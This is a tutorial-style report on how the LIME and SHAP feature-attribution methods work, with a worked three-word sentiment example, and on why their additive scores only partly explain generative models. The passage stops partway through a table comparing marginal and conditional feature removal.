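# SHAP and LIME: how they estimate the influence of features, and why they explain large generative models only in part

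## What a feature attribution is and the example used throughout

LIME and SHAP are two methods for explaining the predictions of machine-learning models. Both take a single prediction, such as a model's classification of a film review as favourable, and give each part of the input a number for how far that part pushed the result up or down. This number is an attribution score, and the full set of scores for one prediction is a feature attribution. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) appeared in 2016 and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in 2017. Both were designed for models that return a label or a number. Generative models return text or images, and the scores explain less of their output, to a degree that depends on how the scores are calculated.

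The methods exist because many modern models are black boxes. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses the term in two senses, for a function too complicated for any human to comprehend and for a function that its owner keeps secret. A large neural network is a black box in the first sense even to someone who has the complete file, because reading its millions or billions of numerical parameters does not reveal why it classified this review as favourable. Commercial language models are usually black boxes in both senses.

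*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, defines explaining a prediction as showing, in words or pictures, how the components of an input relate to the model's output. Its opening example is a model that predicts flu. The explanation is a short list from the patient's record, on which sneezing and headache count towards flu and the absence of fatigue counts against it. A doctor can compare the list with medical knowledge and decide whether to act on the prediction. This explanation is local because it concerns a single patient. A global explanation would describe the model's behaviour over a whole dataset, and a feature that matters globally may not matter for a particular patient.

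Another example in the same paper shows how a local explanation can reveal a problem that test accuracy does not. A classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94 percent of the posts held back for testing. LIME's explanation of one post gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those belonged to the class "Atheism".

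In their general form, SHAP and LIME use only a model's inputs and outputs, so they work equally well on a decision forest, a neural network or a future type of model. Ribeiro and colleagues call this property model-agnostic. The analyst removes part of the input, runs the model again and measures how much the output changes. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, count 26 methods that work on this principle and connect it with John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which tests whether something is a cause by comparing a case that has it with an otherwise similar case that lacks it. Other attribution methods rely on gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input, or on attention weights, numbers inside a language model that govern how much each word draws on the others. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs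 via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) points out that users who reach a proprietary model through a programming interface can see neither.

### Features, masks and values

The sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", from *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), illustrates the vocabulary used in this report. Suppose a model reads it in a film review and returns a sentiment score, high for praise and low for complaint.

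A feature is a part of the input that can receive a score. The analyst chooses what counts as a feature, such as a word, a sentence, a patch of an image, or a column in a table. (Researchers who study the internals of neural networks use the same word for a pattern of neuron activity.) Features need not be the quantities the model computes with. A text model computes with long lists of numbers, but an explanation of it can use the presence or absence of words, because people can read those. The choice of features also limits what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The tint covers the whole picture, so no list of present and absent patches can explain the label.

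A mask is a choice of which features to keep and which to remove before running the model again. It can be written as a string of ones and zeros, one digit per feature. Each additional feature doubles the number of possible masks, so three features allow 8, six allow 64, and twenty allow more than a million.

Most models cannot run on an input with missing features, so whatever the mask removes must be replaced. The replacement, a single value or a distribution of values, is the baseline. Kang and colleagues replace a removed word with a special mask token, and LIME greys out a removed image patch. A medical table has no obvious blank, since every patient has some age, but one can run the model with many ages drawn from the data and average the results. The choice of baseline affects what a score measures. With a neutral blank as the baseline, the score of "never" measures the effect of including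 the word, whereas with "always" as the baseline, it measures the effect of having "never" in place of "always".

The value function assigns each mask a number, v(S), where S is the set of features the mask keeps. For a sentiment classifier, Kang and colleagues use the logit of the positive class, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. Ribeiro and colleagues use the probability itself. In their model-agnostic forms, LIME and SHAP use no information about the model except the values of v at the masks they evaluate.

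### The additive form

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, observed that both methods deliver the same kind of object. It is a small formula that imitates the model's responses to masks:

g(z′) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢ z′ᵢ

Here z′ is a mask over M features, and z′ᵢ is 1 if the mask keeps feature i and 0 if it removes it. The sum runs from i = 1 to M. The constant φ₀ is the formula's prediction for an input with every feature removed, and φᵢ is the attribution score of feature i. The formula predicts the model's output under any mask by adding the scores of the remaining features to φ₀. Suppose that in the flu case φ₀ is 0.1 and the scores are 0.4 for sneezing, 0.2 for headache and −0.1 for the absence of fatigue. The formula then gives 0.6 for the full record and 0.5 for a record with only sneezing left in.

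A simple model that imitates a complicated one in this way is called a surrogate model. LIME fits the scores with a regression that gives more weight to masks close to the full input. SHAP sets each score to the feature's Shapley value, which is its average marginal contribution over all orders in which the features could be added.

However the scores are calculated, the shared formula gives each feature a single score, and so assumes that the feature adds the same amount whatever else is present. For twenty features, it summarises more than a million values of v in 21 numbers. If the model's behaviour is additive, this summary loses no information. Otherwise the scores are an approximation, and one has to check how good it is.

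### Faithfulness and plausibility

Readers cannot check an explanation just by looking at it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, how convincing people find an explanation, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. The paper describes a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real grounds. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because the judge's trust in it has legal consequences.

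An explanation can also help people without revealing how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the odd-looking highlights would put them on guard. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats such practical help as a third quality, utility, which an evaluation should measure separately from the other two.

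No one can observe a model's "reasoning process" directly, so tests of attribution methods commonly define faithfulness more narrowly, as the degree to which an explanation predicts what the model does when someone changes the input. Kang and colleagues, for instance, draw 10,000 random masks for each input and compare the surrogate's predictions with the model's actual outputs. Their measure, R², equals 1 if every prediction is exact and 0 if the surrogate does no better than a constant guess at the average output. Jacovi and Goldberg also recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. They argue that any explanation simpler than the model loses information, and that researchers will probably never find a strictly faithful one. The narrower definition is still limited, because two models could respond identically to every mask but compute their responses differently.

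### How generative models produce text and images

A sentiment classifier returns one number each time it runs, which can be used directly as v(S). Generative models produce a longer output over many steps.

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary, which typically has 50,000 to 200,000 entries, according to Barolo (2026) in *From Tokens To Agents*. At each step the model computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax formula converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, gives an example with a three-word vocabulary. After "The dog chased", logits of 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car" become probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. The software then samples one token at random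 according to these probabilities. A setting called temperature makes the draw more or less predictable. The software appends the token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until a special end token is drawn or the text reaches a maximum length. The text produced so far is called the generated prefix, and the model takes it as input along with the user's prompt. According to Nguyen (2026) in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, a classifier has a single output to explain, whereas each generated token is an output and then also an input.

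The dominant technique for generating images is diffusion, which *Latent Reasoning in Continuous Space for Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) identifies as the basis of Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 2 and Imagen. Other systems predict images token by token, much as language models predict text. Diffusion training adds random noise to finished images a little at a time until nothing recognisable remains, and a neural network learns to reverse the process, as *Image Generation Models* (2026) describes. To generate a new image, the software starts from pure noise and removes it in steps. In the formulation that *Empty SPACE* (2026) uses, the network takes in the current noisy image, the text prompt and the step number at each step, and the result is a slightly cleaner image for the next step. Coarse structure appears before fine detail, which *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) treats as characteristic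 of the approach. The prompt therefore influences the final picture many times, both directly at each step and through the partly finished image that earlier steps have shaped.

### Three words and eight values

The sentiment model is small enough to work through by hand. In the review "Her acting never fails to impress", the features are the words "never", "fails" and "impress". The other words always stay in place, and a neutral blank replaces any feature that a mask removes. The scores below are made up. Positive scores mean praise, negative scores mean complaint and zero is neutral. The scores can be read as log-odds, so that 3 corresponds to a 95 percent probability that the review is favourable and −2 to a probability of 12 percent.

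| Words kept (S) | What the model reads | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | Her acting … … to … | 0 |
| never | Her acting never … to … | −1 |
| fails | Her acting … fails to … | −2 |
| impress | Her acting … … to impress | 2 |
| never, fails | Her acting never fails to … | 1 |
| never, impress | Her acting never … to impress | −1 |
| fails, impress | Her acting … fails to impress | −1 |
| never, fails, impress | Her acting never fails to impress | 3 |

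With all three words removed, the sentence names its subject but contains no judgement, so it scores 0. "Never" alone scores −1 because a bare negation in a review tends to suggest a complaint, even with nothing definite to negate. "Fails" is openly critical and scores −2, while "impress" is openly approving and scores 2.

The values of the pairs depend on how the words combine. "Never fails" denies a fault, which is praise, but the praise is faint because the reader doesn't learn what the acting never fails to do, so its value is 1. "Never … to impress" reads like a statement that the acting does not impress, but it gets only −1 because "impress" still adds some warmth. "Fails to impress" also gets −1, because it is a milder verdict than "fails" alone. The complete sentence gets 3, more than "impress" alone, because it says that the acting impresses every time. The change of sign when "never"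 is removed, from 3 to −1, follows a real observation. Kang and colleagues report that masking "never" in this sentence turns the model's score from positive to negative.

The additive formula assigns "never" a single φ, but the word's effect depends on the words around it. Adding "never" to "impress" alone lowers the value from 2 to −1, while adding it to "fails to impress" raises the value from −1 to 3. LIME and SHAP therefore each need a rule for combining a fall of three points and a rise of four into one number.

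## How LIME fits a simple model around one prediction

LIME combines the two effects of "never" by using regression to fit the additive formula to the model's outputs under many masks. Ribeiro and colleagues reasoned that a model too complicated to imitate everywhere may still behave simply near a single input, much as a short piece of a curve is nearly straight.

### The objective

Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of an input x as the solution to a minimisation problem:

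ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here f is the model and G is a family of models simple enough to read, such as additive formulas or short decision trees. L measures how badly a candidate g imitates f near x, and πₓ weights each masked input by its closeness to x. Ω measures how complicated g is, for instance by the depth of a tree. A more complicated g could imitate f more closely but would be harder to understand, so the objective balances accuracy against simplicity.

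The paper works this out for additive formulas, where L is a weighted sum of squared errors:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over the sampled masks. Each z′ is a mask and z is the input after masking, so f(z) is v(S) from the previous section. Ω limits the formula to at most K non-zero scores. It is zero for a formula within that limit and infinite for any other.

### From input to scores

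The algorithm has five steps:

1. Divide the input into features that a person can recognise.
2. Draw N random masks.
3. Run the model on each masked input and record its output.
4. Weight each masked input by its closeness to the original.
5. Choose K features and fit their scores by weighted least squares.

For text, the features are the distinct words, so a mask that removes "good" removes every occurrence of it (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*). For images, the features are super-pixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. The magazine article *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), shows a photograph that Google's Inception network labelled "tree frog", with "pool table" as a less likely alternative. LIME explains each label separately. The frog's face counted most towards "tree frog",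 while its eyes and hands, which look like billiard balls against the green background, helped to account for "pool table".

The original method randomly picks how many features to keep, with every number equally likely, and then picks which ones. According to *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021), the image software instead keeps or removes each patch with equal probability, and fills each removed patch with its own average colour. For a picture with 72 patches, like the paper's example, nearly every mask keeps between a third and two thirds of the patches, so the regression receives hardly any images that closely resemble the original.

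Most of the computing time goes into running the model. Using 5,000 masks, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction of a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees, here 1,000) in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one Inception prediction took about ten minutes.

The weights come from an exponential kernel:

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is a distance between the original and the masked input, and σ is the kernel width, which sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. For text, the default software uses the cosine distance between the two masks, which equals 1 − √(1 − s/d) when a mask removes s of d features. In the three-word example, the default width gives the full review a weight of 1. The weight drops to 0.76 with one word missing, 0.24 with two missing, and 0.0003 with all three missing.

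Finding the best K features exactly would mean comparing too many combinations, so Ribeiro and colleagues use an approximation they call K-Lasso. The lasso is a regression that penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which makes many of them exactly zero. The algorithm relaxes the penalty until K features have non-zero coefficients. Because the penalty has shrunk these coefficients, the algorithm discards them and refits the chosen features by weighted least squares without a penalty. The released software instead fits its final scores by ridge regression, which adds a mild penalty on large coefficients. Mardaoui and Garreau consider this penalty negligible at the default of 5,000 masks for texts with a few dozen distinct words.

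### The three-word review

The review "Her acting never fails to impress" has only eight masks, so the regression can use them all without sampling. Suppose K is 3, so that every word keeps a score, and all masks have the same weight, as they would under a very wide kernel. Each coefficient is then the average output with the word present minus the average output with it absent. Garreau and Mardaoui derive the same rule for image LIME as the kernel width goes to infinity.

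- never: (−1 + 1 − 1 + 3)/4 − (0 − 2 + 2 − 1)/4 = 0.5 − (−0.25) = 0.75
- fails: (−2 + 1 − 1 + 3)/4 − (0 − 1 + 2 − 1)/4 = 0.25 − 0 = 0.25
- impress: (2 − 1 − 1 + 3)/4 − (0 − 1 − 2 + 1)/4 = 0.75 − (−0.5) = 1.25

The average of all eight outputs is 0.125. Each word is present in half of the masks, so the intercept is 0.125 − (0.75 + 0.25 + 1.25)/2 = −1. The surrogate is therefore

g(z′) = −1 + 0.75 · never + 0.25 · fails + 1.25 · impress

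where each word stands for 1 if the mask keeps it and 0 if not.

| Words kept | Model, v(S) | Surrogate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| never | −1 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| fails | −2 | −0.75 | −1.25 |
| impress | 2 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| never, fails | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| never, impress | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| fails, impress | −1 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| never, fails, impress | 3 | 1.25 | 1.75 |

For the complete review, whose prediction needed explaining, the surrogate gives 1.25 and the model gives 3. The squared errors in the last column add up to 16.5, and the squared differences between the model's outputs and their average add up to 20.875. R² is therefore 1 − 16.5/20.875, or about 0.21, so the surrogate accounts for 21 percent of the variation in the model's output.

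The error in this result comes from the additive form itself, because the model's output depends on how the words combine. More computation would not reduce it, since the regression has already used every possible mask and least squares finds the additive formula with the smallest total squared error under equal weights. "Fails" lowers the output by 2 when it stands alone and by 3 next to "impress", but it raises the output by 2 next to "never" and by 4 when both other words are present. Its score of 0.25 is the average of these four effects, which is close to zero because they partly cancel, even though "fails" changes the output by at least 2 in every case.

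The surrogate also predicts the effect of deleting a word poorly. Without "never", it predicts that the output will drop by 0.75 and remain mildly favourable, but the model's output drops by 4 and turns negative. Unequal weights would make the surrogate fit the masks nearest the full review more closely and would change all three scores, but its four numbers still could not reproduce the model's eight outputs.

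Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest estimating how well the explanation fits the model on the sampled masks and showing the user that estimate. They list the sepia-toned photographs as a separate limitation, which comes from the choice of features.

Poor fits also occur with real models. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) explained a neural network with four hidden layers on eight tabular datasets. The average R² of LIME's linear surrogate ranged from 0.24 on images of handwritten digits to 0.89 on diabetes records. A more flexible surrogate, a decision tree with softened splits, did better on seven of the eight datasets, with averages from 0.52 to 0.96.

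A surrogate can have a high R² and still fit poorly at the input of interest. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, fitted surrogates around 50 points where a small neural network was almost undecided between two classes. The mean squared disagreement between surrogate and network was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood and 0.109 close to the explained points. Only about 4 percent of the samples fell that close, so the larger errors there had little effect on the average. LIME users should therefore check the surrogate's error on the original input as well as its average fit.

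In other cases the linear approximation works well. Ribeiro's April 2016 blog post, *LIME*, explains a random forest's prediction, with a probability of 0.57, that a newsgroup post belonged to the class "Atheism". The words "Host" and "NNTP" had scores of 0.14 and 0.12, so the surrogate predicted a probability of 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31 without them. The forest's own probability without the two words was close to that.

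### What the coefficients estimate

*Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) gives the first mathematical analysis of LIME and examines whether its answers are sensible for models that people already understand. It studies the version for tables, which divides each numerical column into four bins at the quartiles of the data. For each column of a sampled row, a mask then records whether the value falls into the same bin as the original value.

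Suppose the model is linear, f(x) = a₁x₁ + … + a_d x_d + b. The partial derivative of f with respect to xⱼ is aⱼ, the amount by which the output changes when xⱼ increases by one unit and the other inputs stay the same. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that with many samples LIME's coefficient for column j approaches aⱼ multiplied by a constant. If the model ignores a column, aⱼ = 0 and the coefficient approaches zero too, so in this setting LIME does not attribute influence to a column that has none.

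But the constant differs from column to column. In one of Garreau and von Luxburg's experiments, the model was f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂ and the data had ten columns. The theoretical coefficients were about 11.4 for the first column, −4.1 for the second and 0 for the other eight. LIME identified the right columns, but its scores make the first look almost three times as important as the second, although the model is equally sensitive to both. The constants depend on the kernel width and on where the explained value lies relative to the bin edges, and some widths can give an important column a coefficient of zero. Garreau and von Luxburg therefore advise against reading much into the size of the coefficients.

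They also proved that the surrogate's error at the explained input is generally bounded away from zero, however many samples one draws. This is because the surrogate cannot distinguish rows that fall into the same bins. For the explained row, it predicts a weighted average of the model's output over all such rows, which usually differs from the model's output for the row itself.

Later proofs extended the analysis to other kinds of input. Mardaoui and Garreau examined linear text classifiers whose inputs are TF-IDF values, which are high for words that are frequent in a document and rare elsewhere. For these classifiers, LIME's coefficient for a word is approximately 1.36 times the product of the model's weight for the word and the word's TF-IDF value. They also analysed a rule that returns 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". LIME gave large coefficients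 to these three words and nearly zero to the rest.

For images, LIME's scores shrink when features act jointly. Garreau and Mardaoui considered a detector that returns 1 only if every pixel of a certain shape is bright. If the shape extends over p patches, each patch gets a coefficient of about 1/2^(p−1). With four patches that is one eighth each, so the scores add up to a half, although the four patches together raise the output from 0 to 1. LIME identifies the right places but understates their combined effect. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes a further weakness with tables: LIME can produce misleading artefacts for models that divide the data into regions and give each region its own output.

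### Tests with simulated and human users

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on classifiers whose important words they knew. They trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees on reviews of books and DVDs, and limited them to using at most ten words for any prediction. LIME's explanations, also ten words long, recovered over 90 percent of the words the classifiers used. The test was fairly lenient, since the explanations were long enough to include every relevant word and the classifiers were simple.

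The experiments with people began with the newsgroups classifier that relied on "Posting" and other header words. It also relied on the names of people who posted often, so deleting the headers would not have repaired it. To test it on other text, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages about atheism and 819 about Christianity. Its accuracy fell from 94.0 percent on newsgroup posts to 57.3 percent on these pages. They then trained a second version after removing many of the unhelpful words by hand. It scored 88.6 percent on the newsgroup posts and 69.0 percent on the web pages, so anyone choosing by accuracy on the newsgroup posts would have picked the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

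They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, which of the two would do better in the real world. The workers knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each saw six documents, with six highlighted words per explanation. The explanations came from either LIME or a greedy method that deletes the most influential words until the prediction changes. The documents were chosen either at random or by "submodular pick", a procedure for finding a small set of documents whose explanations cover many important words with little repetition. A hundred people took part in each of the four combinations.

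Workers in all four conditions were good at identifying the better classifier, and they did best with LIME and submodular pick. The greedy explanations also worked, so part of the benefit must come from seeing influential words, whichever method selects them.

In another experiment, workers improved the worse classifier by marking words that it should not use. Ten people each looked at ten explanations, each showing ten words, and Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier once for each person without the words that person had marked. Five new people then examined each of these ten classifiers, producing 50 more, and a third round produced 250. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although none of the workers had seen those pages. A sequence of three workers, one from each round, took just under 11 minutes in total and, with submodular pick, removed about 200 words.

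The last experiment used photographs of wolves and huskies. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to recognise snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Two of the predictions were wrong, one for a husky in snow and one for a wolf without snow. The students answered questions about the classifier, then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations and answered again.

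| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the experiment had no comparison group that looked at the pictures a second time without explanations. The flaw also suited LIME, because snow occupies its own patches of the image and always pushes the label in the same direction. The newsgroup headers suit LIME for the same reasons. These experiments are good evidence that LIME helps people notice a single misleading cue, but they provide little evidence about models that depend on combinations of features, as in the review example.

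### Later variants

Researchers have since modified every part of the method. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) review around fifty variants and group them by what they change: how they divide the input into features, how they draw the masks, which surrogate they fit and with what weights, and how they present the result. They found no public code for about half of them, which makes the variants hard to compare.

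LIME lets the analyst choose the kernel that sets the weights. These weights connect LIME to SHAP, because certain weighted linear regressions compute exactly the Shapley values on which SHAP is based, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

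## How SHAP defines a feature's share of a prediction

LIME's scores for the three words depend on which masks the regression uses and how it weights them. SHAP instead starts from a definition of a feature's share, the Shapley value. Lloyd Shapley introduced this value in cooperative game theory in the early 1950s as a rule for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the gain is the model's output for the full input minus its output with every feature removed.

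### Dividing a joint gain

In one experiment, Lundberg and Lee told people a short story about three men who earn money together. The group receives one dollar for every question its best member answers correctly. The first man answers five, the second four and the third none, so they receive $5. Giving all of it to the first man would ignore the $4 that the second could have earned without him.

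Under Shapley's rule, each man's share is the average amount he adds when he joins the group, taken over every order in which the men could join one at a time. In half of the orders, the first man arrives before the second, so the first adds $5 and the second adds nothing. In the other half, the second arrives before the first, so the second adds $4 and the first adds $1. The third man never adds anything. On average, the first man therefore adds $3, the second $2 and the third nothing.

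Lundberg and Lee asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to divide the money, and the participants' answers agreed much better with the Shapley values than with the scores of the other methods tested. This is evidence that Shapley values are plausible, but it does not test whether they are faithful to the model.

The general formula for the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

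The sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the marginal contribution of i to S, which is the change in the model's output when i is added to S. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The features before i can appear in |S|! orders, those after it in (M − |S| − 1)! orders, and all M features in M! orders.

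Three words can be added in six orders. "Never" comes first in two of them, so its contribution to the empty set has a weight of 1/3. It comes last in another two, so its contribution to "fails" and "impress" together also has a weight of 1/3. In the other two it comes second, once after "fails" and once after "impress", and each of those contributions has a weight of 1/6.

### The scores for the review

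The values from the first section give the following contributions. In the first row, "never" moves the output from 0 to −1, "fails" moves it from −1 to 1, and "impress" moves it from 1 to 3.

| Order of joining | never adds | fails adds | impress adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| never, fails, impress | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| never, impress, fails | −1 | 4 | 0 |
| fails, never, impress | 3 | −2 | 2 |
| fails, impress, never | 4 | −2 | 1 |
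| impress, never, fails | −3 | 4 | 2 |
| impress, fails, never | 4 | −3 | 2 |
| **Average** | **1** | **0.5** | **1.5** |

Every row adds up to 3 because every order starts with the empty review at 0 and ends with the complete review at 3. The averages therefore also add up to 3.

"Never" and "fails" both have positive scores, although "never" alone lowers the output by 1 and "fails" alone lowers it by 2. The scores are positive because either word raises the output by 4 when it is added after the other two words, completing the phrase "never fails to impress". The model treats "fails" as strongly unfavourable unless "never" is also present, but someone who reads its score of 0.5 might conclude that the model treats it as mildly favourable.

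The equal-weight regression in the previous section gave 0.75, 0.25 and 1.25. It averaged the same marginal contributions but gave all four contexts of a word equal weight, whereas the Shapley value gives more weight to the empty set and the full set of other words. As a result, the Shapley formula matches the model exactly for the complete review and the empty one, which the regression did not. But over all eight masks, its squared errors add up to 32, against 16.5 for the regression. Its R² is about −0.53, so always guessing the average output would do better. For example, when "never" is removed, the formula predicts 2, but the model gives −1.

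### The four axioms

Shapley supported his rule with a proof that no other rule satisfies a short list of requirements, or axioms. In the notation used here, the usual list is:

- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to v of the full set minus v of the empty set.
- **Symmetry:** two features receive the same score if they make the same marginal contribution to every set that contains neither of them.
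- **Null player:** a feature that adds nothing to any set receives a score of zero.
- **Additivity:** if one value function is the sum of two others, each feature's score is the sum of its scores for those two.

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' article *Shapley value* attributes only three axioms to Shapley himself. His version of efficiency requires that whenever only the members of some group affect the value, they share all of it. A null player therefore gets nothing, so Shapley needs no separate axiom for null players.

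Efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom are easy to accept as conditions of a fair division, but they do not determine the scores. Dividing the total equally among all features that are not null players also satisfies all three, and would give each of the review's three words a score of 1. Only additivity rules out this division. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, note that a standard game theory textbook calls additivity "mathematically convenient" but "not nearly so innocent" as the other axioms, since adding two games has no obvious meaning.

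Whether additivity helps an explanation depends on the model. For a linear model with independent features, Kumar and colleagues show that a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean. This is informative, and dividing the credit equally among the features would hide it. But if the model multiplies independent features that each have a mean of zero, every feature gets the same Shapley value, even if one has a far larger value than the rest.

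The Shapley value can also be uniquely defined without additivity. In *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity*, Young (1982) kept efficiency and symmetry and required that a player's share depend only on that player's own marginal contributions. For explanations, this condition is easier to defend than additivity, because a word's score should reflect what that word does to the output.

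### Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem

Lundberg and Lee built on Young's result to argue that additive explanations should use Shapley values. They require three properties of the scores.

The first property, local accuracy, is the same as efficiency. It requires the surrogate to give the same output as the model for the full input. LIME's equal-weight surrogate lacks this property, since it gave the review 1.25 instead of 3.

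Missingness requires a score of zero for any feature absent from the original input, such as a word the review does not contain. It has no effect in the example because all three words are present.

Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature's marginal contribution rises or stays the same in every context, the feature's score must not fall. Suppose a retrained model outputs 4 instead of 3 for the complete review, while the other seven values stay the same. Each word then contributes one more point when it is added last, so its Shapley value rises by a third of a point.

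According to Lundberg and Lee's theorem, Shapley values are the only scores in an additive formula that have all three properties. They conclude that methods that assign other scores, including LIME with its usual weights, must violate local accuracy, consistency or both.

Lundberg and Lee's statement of the theorem leaves out symmetry, which Young's proof needs, because they considered it redundant in their setting. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, showed that it isn't redundant, using a rule that adds the features in one fixed order and gives each its marginal contribution in that order. If the words of the review are added in reading order, the rule gives −1 to "never", 2 to "fails" and 2 to "impress", as in the first row of the table. These scores add up to 3, and they satisfy consistency because each is a single marginal contribution,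 but they are not the Shapley values.

Requiring symmetry singles out the Shapley value, but the symmetry requirement must itself be justified. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) point out in *Beyond Shapley Values* that the expected contributions add up to the right total whatever probabilities one assigns to the orders. The Shapley value is the special case in which all orders are equally likely, which is a sensible default when nothing is known about the features. When something is known, other choices are possible. For example, Kumar and colleagues describe a proposal to use only orders in which causes come before their effects.

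### What the axioms do not choose

The theorem is correct if symmetry is included, but it gives a unique set of scores only once someone has chosen an additive formula, a list of features and a value function. Lundberg and Lee acknowledge part of this condition when they state the result "for a given simplified input mapping", meaning a fixed way of turning masks into model inputs.

The additive formula may describe the model badly, as it does for the review, where R² is −0.53. The theorem establishes that exactly one additive formula has certain properties, even when no additive formula comes close to the model.

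The choice of features matters just as much. Suppose the analyst treats "never fails" as a single feature, so a mask keeps or removes both words together. The values are then 0 for the empty review, 1 for "never fails", 2 for "impress" and 3 for both. "Never fails" gets a Shapley value of 1 and "impress" gets 2, and the formula now reproduces every value exactly. With single words as features, "impress" scored 1.5, though the model was the same. Both sets of scores satisfy all the axioms, so the analyst has to look at the model's outputs to see that the phrase is the better feature here.

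Tables present the same difficulty. An explanation can represent ages as exact numbers or as ranges, and Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) found in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* that this choice can considerably alter the SHAP importance of features even when the trained classifier stays the same. In a later comparison, *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), grouping values into ranges changed the predicted class in only 0.8 to 5.8 percent of cases but materially changed the SHAP scores in a large majority of cases. The feature rankings barely changed, so the problem affects people who rely on the size of a score more than people who only want to know which features matter most.

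Of the three choices, the value function may have the largest effect. Il Idrissi and colleagues argue that the axioms govern only how to combine the values of the masks, and that "an allocation cannot correct a poorly chosen value function". They advise analysts to decide first which quantity to explain, then how to define v, and then how to divide the result. Sundararajan and Najmi go further, listing several published methods that all compute Shapley values but define v differently, and concluding that these differences make the uniqueness result "meaningless". That word is too strong, because the theorem does settle how to combine the values, but the objection is fair to anyone who cites the theorem as proof that a particular set of SHAP scores is the only correct one.

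### What a removed feature becomes

An analyst has to choose the baseline to define v, and SHAP methods have three main rules for choosing it. Suppose a medical model uses a patient's age and blood pressure, the patient is 80, and the mask removes the blood pressure.

- **Fixed baseline:** the analyst inserts one chosen value, such as the average blood pressure of all patients. In symbols, v(S) = f(x_S, b), where x_S stands for the values of the kept features and b for the baseline values of the others.
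- **Marginal distribution:** the analyst inserts the blood pressures of patients of all ages, one after another, and averages the outputs. Here v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)], where R is the set of removed features and X_R takes its values from the whole dataset.
- **Conditional distribution:** the analyst does the same but uses only the blood pressures of patients who are about 80. Here v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], the average output among cases that share the kept values.

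Marginal removal amounts to using many fixed baselines and averaging the resulting scores. Some papers call it interventional or "off-manifold", and call conditional removal observational or "on-manifold". Sarpong and Commey note that the two methods are equivalent only if the features are independent. Age and blood pressure in the medical example are not independent, since older patients tend to have higher blood pressure.

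A small model shows how far the two can diverge. Suppose a table contains the same column twice, so that x₂ always equals x₁, and the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ uses only the first copy. In the case to be explained, both values are 1, and the mean of each column is 0.

| Features kept | v under marginal removal | v under conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
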